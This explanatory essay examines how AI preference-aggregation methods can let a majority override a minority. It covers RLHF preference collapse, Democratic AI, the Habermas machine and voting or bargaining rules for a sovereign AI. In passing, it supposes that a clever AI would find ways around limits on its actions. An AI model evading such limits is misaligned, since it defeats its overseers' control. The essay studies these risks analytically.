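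Developers could get more of this information from annotators. Under some conditions, two comparisons from each annotator, but not one, are enough to work out what types of people are in the group and how common each type is. How long people take to choose may also help. These methods would let developers give weight to a minority's intense preferences, but they would still have to decide to do so.

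### From a 51–49 split to nearly 100%

Even when the scores reflect a close division accurately, the next stage of training can exaggerate it. The result depends on the strength of optimisation, meaning how hard developers push the model towards high scores and away from its starting behaviour. In the ideal case, the share of outputs that an answer gets is proportional to

(its share at the start) × e^(strength × score).

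If annotators prefer one answer to another by 51 to 49, the answers' scores differ by ln(51/49), or about 0.04. Training multiplies the starting ratio of the two answers' probabilities by 51/49 raised to the power of the training strength. The table shows how often the model gives the majority's answer.

| Strength | 51–49 split, even start | 60–40 split, even start | 51–49 split, majority's answer starts at 20% |
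|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 21% |
| 10 | 60% | 98% | 27% |
| 100 | 98% | over 99.9% | 93% |

If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, a strength of 1 makes it give each answer as often as the annotators preferred it. At a strength of 100, it almost always gives the answer that the 51 preferred, even though the reward model scores the two answers almost equally. With a larger majority, this happens at a much lower strength.

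The last column shows that a majority can also get too little weight. If the model rarely gave the majority's answer before training, weak optimisation does little to change that. So a developer who wants the model's answers to match the division of opinion cannot rely on a low optimisation strength. The calculation assumes that training reaches its ideal result, and a strength of 10 may have different effects in systems that measure scores differently.

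*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a model virtually disregards minority preferences. In the paper's example, preferences split 51–49. With no penalty for moving away from the starting model, a model maximises its average score by giving the majority's answer every time. The paper shows that the problem persists even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, so better data alone would not solve it.

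### Evidence of collapse

*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) finds a similar pattern when models estimate public opinion. It compares their estimates with survey results from different countries and counts opinion as divided when no answer has more than 60% support, which includes a 51–49 split. By that definition, opinion is divided in 56.8% of the combinations of question and country in one dataset and 41.8% of the cases in another.

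When researchers asked models directly for the distribution of opinion on these divided questions, the models put too much weight on one answer. The paper's method came closer to the survey results on these questions, and its estimates stayed similarly concentrated on questions where one answer dominated. This is good evidence that models can describe a divided public as more united than it is, but weaker evidence about the cause, since the mistake could have reasons unrelated to the strength of optimisation. Xiao and colleagues cite similar findings from 2023, when models often gave the dominant opinion more than 99% probability.

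Two papers assess the penalty for leaving the starting model differently, though their claims are compatible. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, at the ideal result, the penalty keeps some probability on every option that had some in the starting model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty only pushes against it and needs careful tuning. Neither paper is specifically about political or moral disagreement. In the table, the answer favoured by the minority of 49 never quite reaches zero, but a 2% share gives them little weight.

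Favouring the majority's answer beyond its share of annotators can make a model better. If 51% of annotators recognise the correct answer to a sum, a model that gives that answer 98% of the time is better than one that is wrong as often as the annotators are. Any harm depends on whether the minority is wrong about a fact or wants something different.

### Ways to avoid it

One approach is to change what training rewards. The 2026 paper on mode collapse proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that rare outcomes earn more. A model would then produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards instead of always producing the one with the highest reward. Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty with a bonus for variety, set so that the model's answers match the annotators' preferences. In the 51–49 case, the model would give the majority's answer 51% of the time,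 regardless of how often it gave that answer before this training.

In practice the match was far from exact. Xiao and colleagues tested a version of their method on two language models that are small and old by current standards. On a scale where zero is a perfect match, the gap between the trained model and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 (about 29%) for one and from 1.16 to 0.68 (about 41%) for the other. These figures measure agreement with the reward model, so they can't be used to detect a minority that the reward model had misjudged.

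Developers can also train several reward models for people with different views, then show users a range of answers, look for a statement that everyone accepts, or pick one of the models at random each time. Some methods go further and adapt the model to each user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for this partly because minorities can lose on several things at once under a shared model. Someone with unusual tastes in formality, detail and style is badly served on all three, much as a persistent minority loses vote after vote.

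Personalisation works well when each person can have a different answer, though some researchers want to limit it because it might reinforce what people already believe. But it cannot settle what a group should do when the same result applies to everyone, and a majority can do the most harm in those decisions.

Nash learning from human feedback can be good for people in total while giving a minority nothing. It trains a model to win as many comparisons as possible against the strongest opponent, rather than scoring each answer. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, its ideal result is a maximal lottery, which gives the majority's answer every time when people split 51–49 between two answers. Yet when annotators' choices are very consistent, no method that sees one comparison per annotator can offer a better guarantee against distortion, which measures how far the total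 benefit to people falls short of the best possible. The standard method's worst case is at least about twice as bad.

### An AI trained to win votes

An older experiment, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), tried to use people's votes to learn what they want. Groups of four people played an investment game in which they could earn real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same number, from 2 to 10 depending on the group. Players chose how many coins to keep and how many to put into a shared fund, which grew by 60%. A redistribution scheme then divided the fund among them.

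The researchers compared three familiar schemes. The first split the fund equally, the second paid people in proportion to the coins they had contributed, and the third in proportion to the fraction of their own coins they had contributed. The researchers then built simulated players that imitated the choices of thousands of people in earlier games, and trained an AI to design a fourth scheme that would win as many of these players' votes as possible.

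New players tried the AI's scheme and a rival for ten rounds each before voting. The AI's scheme got 66.2% of the votes against the equal split, 60.8% against payment by coins contributed and 54.5% against payment by fraction contributed. Against this last rival, it got only 47.4% in the two most unequal groups, where the poorer players had 2 or 4 coins, which is too close to half to show a reliable preference either way. In a separate test, it got 63.3% against schemes run by people who had practised the game.

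The winning scheme mostly rewarded players for the fraction of their own coins they contributed, but paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. It did not simply take from the richer player, although the three poorer players could have outvoted them every time.

The researchers trained a second AI with simulated players who were purely self-interested, and in unequal groups it paid mainly the three poorer players. It lost to the first AI, which got 57.2% of the votes. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which left less money for everyone, including the majority the scheme was meant to please.

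The ability to withhold something the others needed therefore protected the richer player. If the second AI could have taken the coins directly, the three poorer players might have preferred its scheme.

The voting was also less majoritarian than the paper's description of majority elections suggests. The AI's training rewarded every extra vote, including a fourth vote after it already had three. In the real games, a scheme's chance of being used for a group's last rounds equaled its share of the votes. The AI therefore had a reason to please the richer player that it wouldn't have had if three votes had guaranteed a win.

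Koster and colleagues warned that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense, a "tyranny of the majority". They thought the danger was less acute in their game because disadvantaged people outnumber advantaged ones in real income distributions. That is a reasonable defence of this experiment, but not of using the method on questions where the minority is the weaker group. They suggested designers could add constraints to protect particular groups, and said they were not proposing to let AI govern.

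### What averaging gives a minority

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyses a proposal for self-driving cars to act on the average of people's values, which might seem fairer than letting the larger group win. The proposal came from the Moral Machine project, which asked millions of people whom a car should save in an unavoidable accident. Each person's values are represented as a list of weights on features of the outcomes, such as how many people die and how old they are. The weights are then averaged across people, and the car chooses the outcome that scores best.

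Feffer and colleagues studied a simple case with two groups, each of whose members share the same values. If each group's values are represented by an arrow, the average points somewhere between the two. When the arrows point in nearly opposite directions, they mostly cancel out, and what remains points largely in the majority's direction.

A minority therefore gets less than its share, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree on more choices. If a minority of 30% disagrees with the majority on half of all choices, it gets its way in about 26% of these disputes. If they disagree on 94% of choices, it gets its way in only about 4%. A minority of 49% gets its way in about 49% of disputes in the first case and 42% in the second. If the two groups disagreed on every choice, even a minority of 49% would lose every dispute, as it would under an ordinary majority vote.

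These figures assume that everyone reports their values honestly, but members of either group could exaggerate to pull the average towards their own values. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can choose a report that brings the average exactly to its true values, whatever the minority reports. If the two sides reach a point where neither wants to change its report, the majority wins every dispute. No such point exists when the groups are close in size and strongly opposed.

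Real groups are not perfectly united, and most people answering a survey would not know enough to exaggerate in the right direction. But an AI adviser could tell them how, and the larger group would gain most from the advice. Feffer and colleagues point out that following the values of one randomly chosen person would give each group a chance proportional to its size and remove the incentive to lie. But this method ignores everyone else's values, which is hard to defend when the decision is momentous.

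### The Habermas machine

The Habermas machine looks for a statement that people with different opinions can accept. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, including some of the researchers behind Democratic AI, presented it in *Science* in 2024 and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a group write their opinions on a topic, and a language model uses those opinions to draft possible group statements.

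The system chooses among these statements in two stages of voting. It first generates 16 candidates and predicts how each member would rank them. The Schulze method, a voting rule that picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, then selects one statement. The system repeats this until it has four statements. The members themselves then rank the four, and the Schulze method picks the winner. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), groups that used the system moved towards a common position and became less polarised.

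Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions had a non-negligible influence on the winning statement. They divided each group by whether members had agreed or disagreed with an initial question, converted the opinions and the winning statement into numbers that represent their meaning, and estimated how much each opinion had contributed.

Chooi and colleagues, including Ariel Procaccia, who also co-wrote the 2026 survey, object that this was true only on average. The Schulze method lets even a slight majority override everyone else, so it guarantees nothing to the minority in a particular group. They imagine a language model that produces 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the method selects the insult.

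Language models can also leave out minority opinions when they summarize people's contributions before a vote, and even a fair vote among the summaries cannot restore an opinion that all of them omit. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues, who found that summaries written by language models consistently under-represented minority perspectives and changed with the order of the contributions.

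To protect minorities in every case, Chooi and colleagues want the winning statement to be in the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin defined as the set of options that no group of voters can block. A group can block a statement if its members all prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it. A group with 30% of the voters must prefer more than 70% of them, and a group with 49% more than 51%. In the example with the insult, two voters out of 100 could block it because they would both prefer the other 99% of statements.

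One way to find such a statement is to start with one more statement than there are voters. Each voter in turn removes the statement they like least, and the last one left wins. For a large population, Chooi and colleagues prove that a random sample of voters and statements gives nearly the same guarantee. The required sample size does not grow with the population, but by their formula, getting within 10 percentage points of the full guarantee with 95% confidence still takes almost 11,000 statements.

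In simulations, their method found statements close to meeting the standard, while the Schulze method sometimes chose statements far from it. But ChatGPT generated both the statements and the imaginary voters' preferences, so the simulations do not show how real groups would react. The veto also depends on what the language model tends to write. If 60% of its statements insulted the minority, even a minority of 49% could not block them, because the statements it preferred would make up only 40% of the total. Whoever chose or trained the model could therefore weaken a minority's veto without changing the voting rule.

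### Texts and outcomes

These systems have much less power over people than a government does. A language model produces text, and someone who dislikes its answer can ask again, ignore it or use a different model. The Habermas machine proposes a statement, which members of the discussion group can reject. Democratic AI divided small sums among people who had agreed to play a game. None of these systems imposes an outcome on a society, so they provide no direct evidence of how often a majority would use an AI to ruin a minority.

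The majority in the training data may also differ from the majority of the public. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* cites evidence that models' opinions are closer to those of liberal, educated and Western groups than to those of others. A view held by most people in the world could easily be a minority view among annotators. In that case, stronger optimisation would give more weight to a small, unelected group.

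A view held by 51% of annotators can end up in 51% of a model's answers or in nearly all of them, depending on how developers prepare the labels, which answers they compare and how strongly they optimise. These decisions look technical, and a minority might never learn that anyone had made them. If developers used similar methods to set the goal of a sovereign AI, they would be deciding how much weight the minority gets.

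An AI that can fully carry out collective decisions could still harm people even if it copied the division of opinion exactly. A chatbot that gives the minority's answer 49% of the time serves many people over many conversations, but an AI that chose one permanent policy with the same odds would have a 51% chance of ruining the 49% of people in the minority.

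## Rules that would deny a bare majority complete control of an AI

Cederborg's fifth premise is that the AI always picks the Condorcet winner. The AI's designers control this premise, unlike the other four, which concern what people want and what they can do to each other. The designers could instead choose a rule that gives minorities some power. Most of the alternatives would stop the policy in the running example, at least under some assumptions, but each gives someone else too much power, and it is not always obvious who.

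### Bargaining as if one ballot will decide

Suppose everyone writes down their favourite plan and the AI draws one ballot at random. A plan on 51% of the ballots then has a 51% chance of winning. The majority is no longer sure to win, so it has a reason to look for a compromise.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, recommend a rule of this kind to people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Such a person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates can trade votes and propose compromises before they vote, and each option then gets a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord see the rule's resistance to the tyranny of the majority as an advantage.

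Yudkowsky suggested using the same parliament for coherent extrapolated volition, with delegates who represent people instead of theories. He hoped it would let a small number of people who cared deeply about animals prevent cruelty to animals without having to seize control of the AI. In the version Cederborg analyses, the delegates bargain as if the AI will draw a ballot at random, but it carries out the plan with the most votes.

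In the running example, suppose the 49 would vote for a plan that suits them and costs each member of the majority 100. If the two sides fail to agree, each of the 51 expects

0.51 × 1 − 0.49 × 100 = −48.49.

A plan that leaves everyone alone is worth 0, so the majority would accept it. The 49 would accept it too, unless their own plan was worth more than about 104 to each of them.

The majority gives way because of the harm in the minority's plan. If the 49 wanted only to be left alone, each of the 51 would expect 0.51 from a failure to agree, which is better than 0. The minority would then have to give the majority something in return for agreeing, which an aggressive minority does not have to do. It could offer each of the 51 0.6 units, which would take about 0.62 from each of the 49, though the majority could hold out for much more.

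Threats can also give a tiny group a lot of power. Suppose 1% of people want everyone else to suffer a loss of 1,000. The others each face a 1% chance of that loss, which is an expected loss of 10, so they would accept any deal in which they lose less than 10. If the group wanted them to lose only 10, the expected loss would be 0.1, and the group could demand only a hundredth as much.

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg imagines a few fanatics who want the AI to hurt all heretics as much as possible. They settle for a lesser punishment, which could still be horrific, because they prefer getting it for certain to a small chance of the greatest one. The deal depends on this preference, or on their wanting something else, such as resources. If they valued only the harm, in exact proportion to its size, they would value a 1% chance of inflicting 1,000 units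 of harm as much as inflicting 10 for certain, and they would reject any deal that guaranteed less than 10.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added to Arbital in 2023. He supposed that 1% of people sincerely wanted to create hell for everyone else, and that hell was 100 times as bad as heaven was good. If heaven is worth 1, the random ballot gives the other 99% an expected value of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. They would be slightly better off with nothing, so the 1% could "steal the entire future". He concluded that this was more than enough reason not to start from a random ballot. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement his proposal.

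The 1% have this much power only because hell is much more bad than heaven is good. If the two were equally extreme, the random ballot would be worth 0.98 to everyone else, and the 1% could extract little more than 2% of what everyone else would otherwise have. Nobody knows how the best and worst futures a powerful AI could create would compare. A reviewer of Cederborg's post doubted that a real superintelligence would have values as clean and easy to analyse as these, but thought the problem could arise among just five people if one was a sadist.

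Cederborg convincingly explains why the rule once looked safe. People rarely believe in a moral theory under which other theories should suffer, so the problem hardly arises when the delegates represent one person's moral views. But among billions of people, some will certainly want others to suffer.

### Supermajorities and rules against harm

A simpler protection is to require more votes. If the AI needed 67 votes out of 100, the 51 could not pass their policy alone. But they could change it so that 16 members of the minority also gained 1 each. The policy would then pass with 67 votes and ruin the other 33, for a net loss of 3,233.

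A supermajority rule also needs a default for what the AI does when no plan gets enough votes. In a legislature, the default is usually the existing law, and members can try again next year. A sovereign AI might switch itself off or leave people to govern themselves. The rule favours people who prefer the default, whatever it is. Suppose 60 of 100 people have a disease, and the AI could cure it by using land that the other 40 want to keep as a park. If a plan needs 67 votes, the 40 can keep their park and leave the 60 ill.

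Arbital suggests a similar default for coherent extrapolated volition. Where people's extrapolated wishes don't agree, as with pizza toppings, the AI should leave things alone. This default is sensible when inaction hurts nobody. It would protect the 49 in the running example, but not the 60 who need a cure.

The strictest threshold is unanimity. Cederborg considers a version in which delegates may vote only for Pareto improvements, changes that make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. This would remove the fanatics' threat of torture, because torture makes its victims worse off. But he argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that no Pareto improvement exists for a large group of people. Whatever a powerful AI does, even if it does nothing, will make things worse for someone. If it leaves heretics unpunished, for example, the fanatics will think the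 world has become worse.

The effect of forbidding an AI to make anyone worse off depends on what it compares its plans with. If it compares them with what would happen if it did nothing, then doing nothing is always permissible, but any one of eight billion people could block any other plan. Designers could make the rule less strict by counting only losses of health, freedom or property and ignoring a fanatic's disappointment. They would then be deciding which harms matter, and people whose deepest concerns they left out would have no protection.

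A rule against harm also doesn't require the majority to share new wealth. If everyone has 0 under the default and the AI can produce 1,000 units, a plan that gives all 1,000 to the 51 harms nobody. The rule protects the minority even less when the default is terrible. If everyone would die unless the AI acted, a plan that kept the 49 alive as servants would count as an improvement for them.

The proportional veto that Chooi and colleagues want for group statements is a compromise between majority rule and unanimity. It would let a united 49% block a plan to hurt them as much as possible, but it might not protect them from a milder plan if designers had filled the list of options with worse ones.

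Vetoes can also encourage haste, as the two-thirds threshold did in Cederborg's referendum scenario. In another of his scenarios, all five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council must approve the launch of a sovereign AI. If a new political movement looks likely to take over one of the five countries, the current governments have a reason to launch the AI before they finish checking its design.

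### Adding up everyone's preferences

If an AI adds up the gains and losses in the running example, it gets −4,849 and rejects the policy. But it is hard to find numbers that it can add across people. Economists represent a person's preferences with a utility function, which gives higher numbers to options that the person likes more. The units are arbitrary, so we can't tell from Alice's numbers for coffee and tea and Bob's numbers for beer and vodka which of them cares more.

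In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord propose solving this by rescaling everyone's numbers to have the same variance, which is the average squared distance from a person's own mean. They want to give everyone "equal say", and one possible reason to rescale is to stop a person with extremely strong preferences from dominating the result. They focus on comparing moral theories but believe their arguments are also relevant to comparing people.

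Whether this rescaling protects the 49 people in the minority depends on which options the AI uses to measure the variance. Suppose it uses only two, adopting the policy and not adopting it. Each member of the majority values these at 1 and 0, and each member of the minority at −100 and 0. After rescaling, the gap between the two options is the same size for everyone, so the policy wins by 51 to 49, as it would in an ordinary vote.

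Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors prefer a broad version, which measures variance across all the decisions that someone might face, partly because some decisions matter more to one party than to another. Suppose that each person's numbers have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 100 units across all possible plans for the future. The policy is then worth 0.01 to each of the 51 and −1 to each of the 49. The total is −48.49, so the AI rejects the policy.

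But Cederborg found that the broad version could hand control to one very unusual person. His example is Bob, who values exactly one option and thinks all the others are equally worthless. If there are n options and Bob gives his favourite a value of 1 and the others 0, his mean is 1/n and his variance is

(1/n) × (1 − 1/n),

or roughly 1/n. His standard deviation is therefore about 1/√n. When the AI divides his numbers by this to make his variance 1, the gap between his favourite and everything else grows to about √n.

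Most people have much smaller gaps, because they would be nearly as happy with many slight variations on their favourite future and nearly as miserable with many variations on the worst one. Suppose there are 10²⁴ options and each of eight billion other people loses 10 standard deviations under Bob's favourite. They lose 8 × 10¹⁰ units in total, but Bob gains about 10¹², more than 12 times as much. The AI therefore carries out Bob's plan even if everyone else thinks it is the worst one possible. A plan that settles only 80 yes-or-no questions can do so in about 10²⁴ ways.

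Bob has to be extremely particular. If he were equally happy with 200 of the 10²⁴ plans, his gap would shrink enough for the other eight billion people to outvote him. But as the number of possible plans grows, so does the number he can be equally happy with and still win. With 100 yes-or-no questions, he could be happy with more than 190 million plans. Cederborg points out that two other scaling methods in the same paper also put Bob in charge. These methods are even worse than equal variance because they average distances without squaring them, which makes Bob's gap grow in proportion to n itself.

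Designers could reduce Bob's power by giving his favourite plan more weight in the calculation of variance. If it counted for a millionth of the total, his gap would be only about 1,000. But they would have to do the same for every plan that someone in Bob's position might favour, and the weights cannot add up to more than the total.

Another method gives everyone's best option a value of 1 and their worst a value of 0. This would leave Bob with no more power than anyone else, but it favours people who find every plan either perfect or intolerable over people who see degrees between them. The same problem arises when the method is used to weigh moral theories. In the paper's example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1% confident that lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. On this scale, a lie is as bad under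 the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the first, so she must tell the truth.

These methods also depend on people describing their preferences honestly. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states that every scaling method is vulnerable to lying unless it makes one party a dictator or sometimes picks an option that everyone likes less than another. An AI that could extrapolate people's wishes accurately might not be fooled, but if an obedient AI relied on what people told it, everybody would soon claim to be like Bob.

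### Letting people decide about themselves

Cederborg thinks these rules share a deeper problem, because each lets an AI take its preferences about a person from everybody else and gives that person almost no say. He believes a sufficiently clever AI would find ways around most limits on its actions, so what it wants for a person matters more than what the rules forbid. He would therefore give each person meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts.

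*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* describes a rule under which the AI would ignore any wish about a person unless the wish showed concern for that person's well-being or the person would approve of the AI taking it into account. The AI would then ignore a majority's wish to hurt the minority, and fanatics could no longer use the threat of torture in negotiations.

This rule works better against malice than against greed. In the running example, the 51 might want only a slightly lower tax bill. The AI would still count that wish, even if granting it ruined the other 49, because the wish is not about them. The exception for well-being also admits the wishes of people who mean well, such as the Catholics in Masley's imaginary town who oppose a mosque because they want to save their neighbours from hell. Cederborg says this kind of influence is necessary for safety but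 not sufficient.

He also argues that no AI can both give individuals this influence and do what a group wants. Imagine that billions of people agree about everything except whether Dave should like cracking his knuckles. Dave wants to keep liking it, and everyone else wants the AI to change him. They all feel equally strongly, nobody has any view about individual autonomy, and everyone agrees that the group wants to stop it. To do what the group wants, the AI has to change Dave, which denies him influence over wishes about himself.

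Cederborg compares this to the relationship between a person and their cells. Someone who wanted to upload their mind to a computer might be happy for all their cells to die afterwards. If an AI carried out that wish, the death of the cells would not mean it had misunderstood the person. Similarly, what a group wants is not always good for its members.

The argument is valid but depends heavily on what "doing what a group wants" means. Real groups often want to limit their own power, but the example excludes this by assuming that nobody cares about autonomy. An AI could also follow the group on roads and taxes while letting each person decide what happens to their own knuckles. Cederborg would say that such an AI no longer does what the group wants, but it might still be a good AI.

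Amartya Sen discovered a more surprising conflict in 1970, in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*. He showed that individual rights can clash even with what everybody wants. In his example, Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. There are three options, which they rank as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
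| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather suffer through the book than let Lewd enjoy it, while Lewd thinks it would do Prude good. If each has the right to decide whether to read it, Prude chooses not to and Lewd chooses to. But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. Rights therefore put "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it" and "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it", while unanimity puts "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it". This is a cycle, like the majority cycles in ordinary voting. Sen proved that no rule can always avoid such conflicts if it respects unanimous preferences and gives at least two people the final say over one choice each.

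Sen later suggested giving less weight to unanimous preferences when they rest on wishes about other people's private lives. Both characters have such wishes, so Lewd reads the book. His suggestion is close to Cederborg's rule, which also ignores some wishes about other people.

Allan Gibbard replied in 1974 that people can waive their rights. If Prude insists on not reading the book, Lewd will read it, which Prude likes even less, so Prude has a reason to give up his right. Others have suggested that the two could sign a contract, but Sen doubted that anyone could enforce it without policing what people read at home. An AI could easily do this policing, which would make the contract enforceable but would still invade people's privacy.

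Robert Nozick replied, also in 1974, that rights remove some decisions from the group before it chooses, rather than ranking outcomes. Prude and Lewd each decide what to read, and the group chooses among the remaining possibilities. An AI built this way would never put Dave's knuckles to a vote.

Nozick's approach seems the most useful for protecting minorities. It sometimes leaves people with a result that they all like less than another, but this is a small drawback if the alternative is letting a majority ruin people. It doesn't settle which decisions are private, though. Dave's knuckles are an easy case, but a mosque is harder because it affects what its neighbours see and hear.

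### Bargaining from a fixed starting point

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a bargaining rule that picks the plan with the largest product of everyone's gains, measured from what each person would get if talks failed. If one person gained nothing, the product would be zero, so the rule picks a plan that benefits everyone whenever one exists. The units used to measure each person's gains don't affect the choice, because doubling one person's numbers doubles the product for every plan and leaves the ranking of plans unchanged.

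Suppose that people in the running example can pay each other, and that a unit of money is worth one unit of benefit to everybody. Nash's rule always rejects the policy, because dropping it leaves more to share. But the payments depend on what would have happened without an agreement:

| If talks fail | Each of the 51 ends up with | Each of the 49 ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| There is no policy | 0 | 0 |
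| Everyone loses 50 in a civil war | 0 | 0 |
| A random ballot decides between the policy and no policy | +25.24 | −26.27 |
| The policy takes effect | +49.49 | −51.51 |

In the last row, dropping the policy saves 4,849 units. Nash's rule divides this equally, so everyone ends up 48.49 units better off than if talks had failed. Each member of the majority therefore receives nearly 50 units for giving up a policy that was worth only 1. Each member of the minority still loses more than half of the 100 units the policy would have cost them, even though the AI never carries it out.

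The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives everyone the same fraction of their maximum possible gain, also needs a starting point. Cederborg warns that reasonable-sounding starting points can hide large differences in power, as the random ballot did for years. Countries with strong armies are unlikely to accept a starting point that ignores their strength, but one that takes it into account rewards people for being able to hurt others.

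### Giving everyone a share

Another approach is to divide resources instead of agreeing on how to use them. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss a version for charitable giving, in which donors split their money among charities in proportion to their confidence in the moral theories that recommend each one. They say that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, and that no earlier account of moral uncertainty supports it. If an AI divided resources among groups of people in proportion to their size, a 51% majority would control 51% of the resources and could not vote to take the rest.

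In *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, Roko (2024) suggests giving everyone a separate utopia, designed with the help of an AI that represents them. Basic rules would forbid unwanted torture and using one utopia as a weapon against another. In some ways this resembles the right to leave a DAO with one's money, except that everyone would have a separate place from the start. A commenter on the proposal adds that an aligned superintelligence could impose equal shares of computing power, so people might not have to bargain.

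Cederborg objects that some of these AIs would aim to hurt people in other utopias. He imagines that Bob, who is not cruel, believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics, and that Steve is a heretic. Bob's AI cannot do anything to Steve himself, but it could create a mind so similar to Steve's that Steve would think of it as himself. The AI could design this mind so that it agrees to be created and its own thoughts then make it suffer. Nobody would be torturing the mind, so the AI would not have broken the rule against torture.

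Roko replied that further rules could prevent this, and that Bob's AI shouldn't even know that Steve exists. Cederborg thinks that fixing each loophole as people discover it would not be enough, because a cleverer AI could find others. He again proposes giving each person influence over which wishes about that person any AI adopts. He argues that everyone can have this influence without contradiction, because it applies to wishes and not to outcomes. That might avoid conflicts like Sen's, but it also means nobody can be sure of getting any particular outcome. Roko answered that influence over a single AI's preferences would cause more conflict than giving people separate places.

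Roko also suggested a way to settle disputes between utopias. Anyone who objected to something in another utopia could stop it by giving up as many resources as it used. Both sides' resources would then be destroyed, which would give them a reason to negotiate. Cederborg replied that a 55% majority who needed few resources could use this rule to destroy everyone else's. Out of 100 units, the majority could give up 45 of its 55 to destroy the minority's 45 and still have 10 left, so equal shares per person would not protect the minority from a united majority.

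Without such a mechanism, division works well against a majority that only wants more for itself, but less well when people care about what happens everywhere or when everyone has to live with the same decision, such as whether anyone may create new minds. Roko admitted he had no fully satisfactory answer to people who want to decide what happens in other people's utopias.

### Agreeing on a rule

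People who disagree about the result might still agree on a method, and Yudkowsky hoped coherent extrapolated volition could be that method. He compares such people to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree that experiments can settle the question.

Cederborg thinks that this kind of comparison is misleading. An electron has a mass whichever method scientists use to measure it, but a group has no will until someone chooses a rule for resolving its members' disagreements, and the members also disagree about which rule to use. He therefore doubts that a clever AI, or an idealised version of some wise person, could find the right rule for the designers. A "last judge", an idealised person with a veto over the finished design, might still prevent a disaster, but could fail to do so if the designers idealised the judge incorrectly.

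Even if Cederborg is right that there is no group will to discover, some rules could be much better than others at preventing a majority from ruining people. Nobody has tried any of them on an AI with this much power, so the comparison relies on thought experiments.

| Rule | What happens to the policy in the running example | Who gains undue power |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | It passes | Any solid majority |
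| Bargaining as if one ballot will decide | The majority drops it, perhaps for a payment | People who sincerely want to do the most harm to others |
| Supermajority | It fails unless the 51 win over enough of the others | People who benefit from the default |
| No harm to anyone | It fails | Anyone who objects to a change, and a majority that takes all the new wealth |
| Sum of preferences with equal variance | It fails if the AI measures variance across a wide range of plans | People who care about almost nothing except one exact plan |
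| Influence over wishes about oneself | It fails if the motive is malice, but can pass if the motive is greed | People who decide which wishes are about someone else |
| Nash bargaining | It fails, but the 49 may have to pay | People who would do best if talks failed |
| Division of resources | It fails if the 49 can live on their own share | Groups willing to spend their share on destroying other people's |
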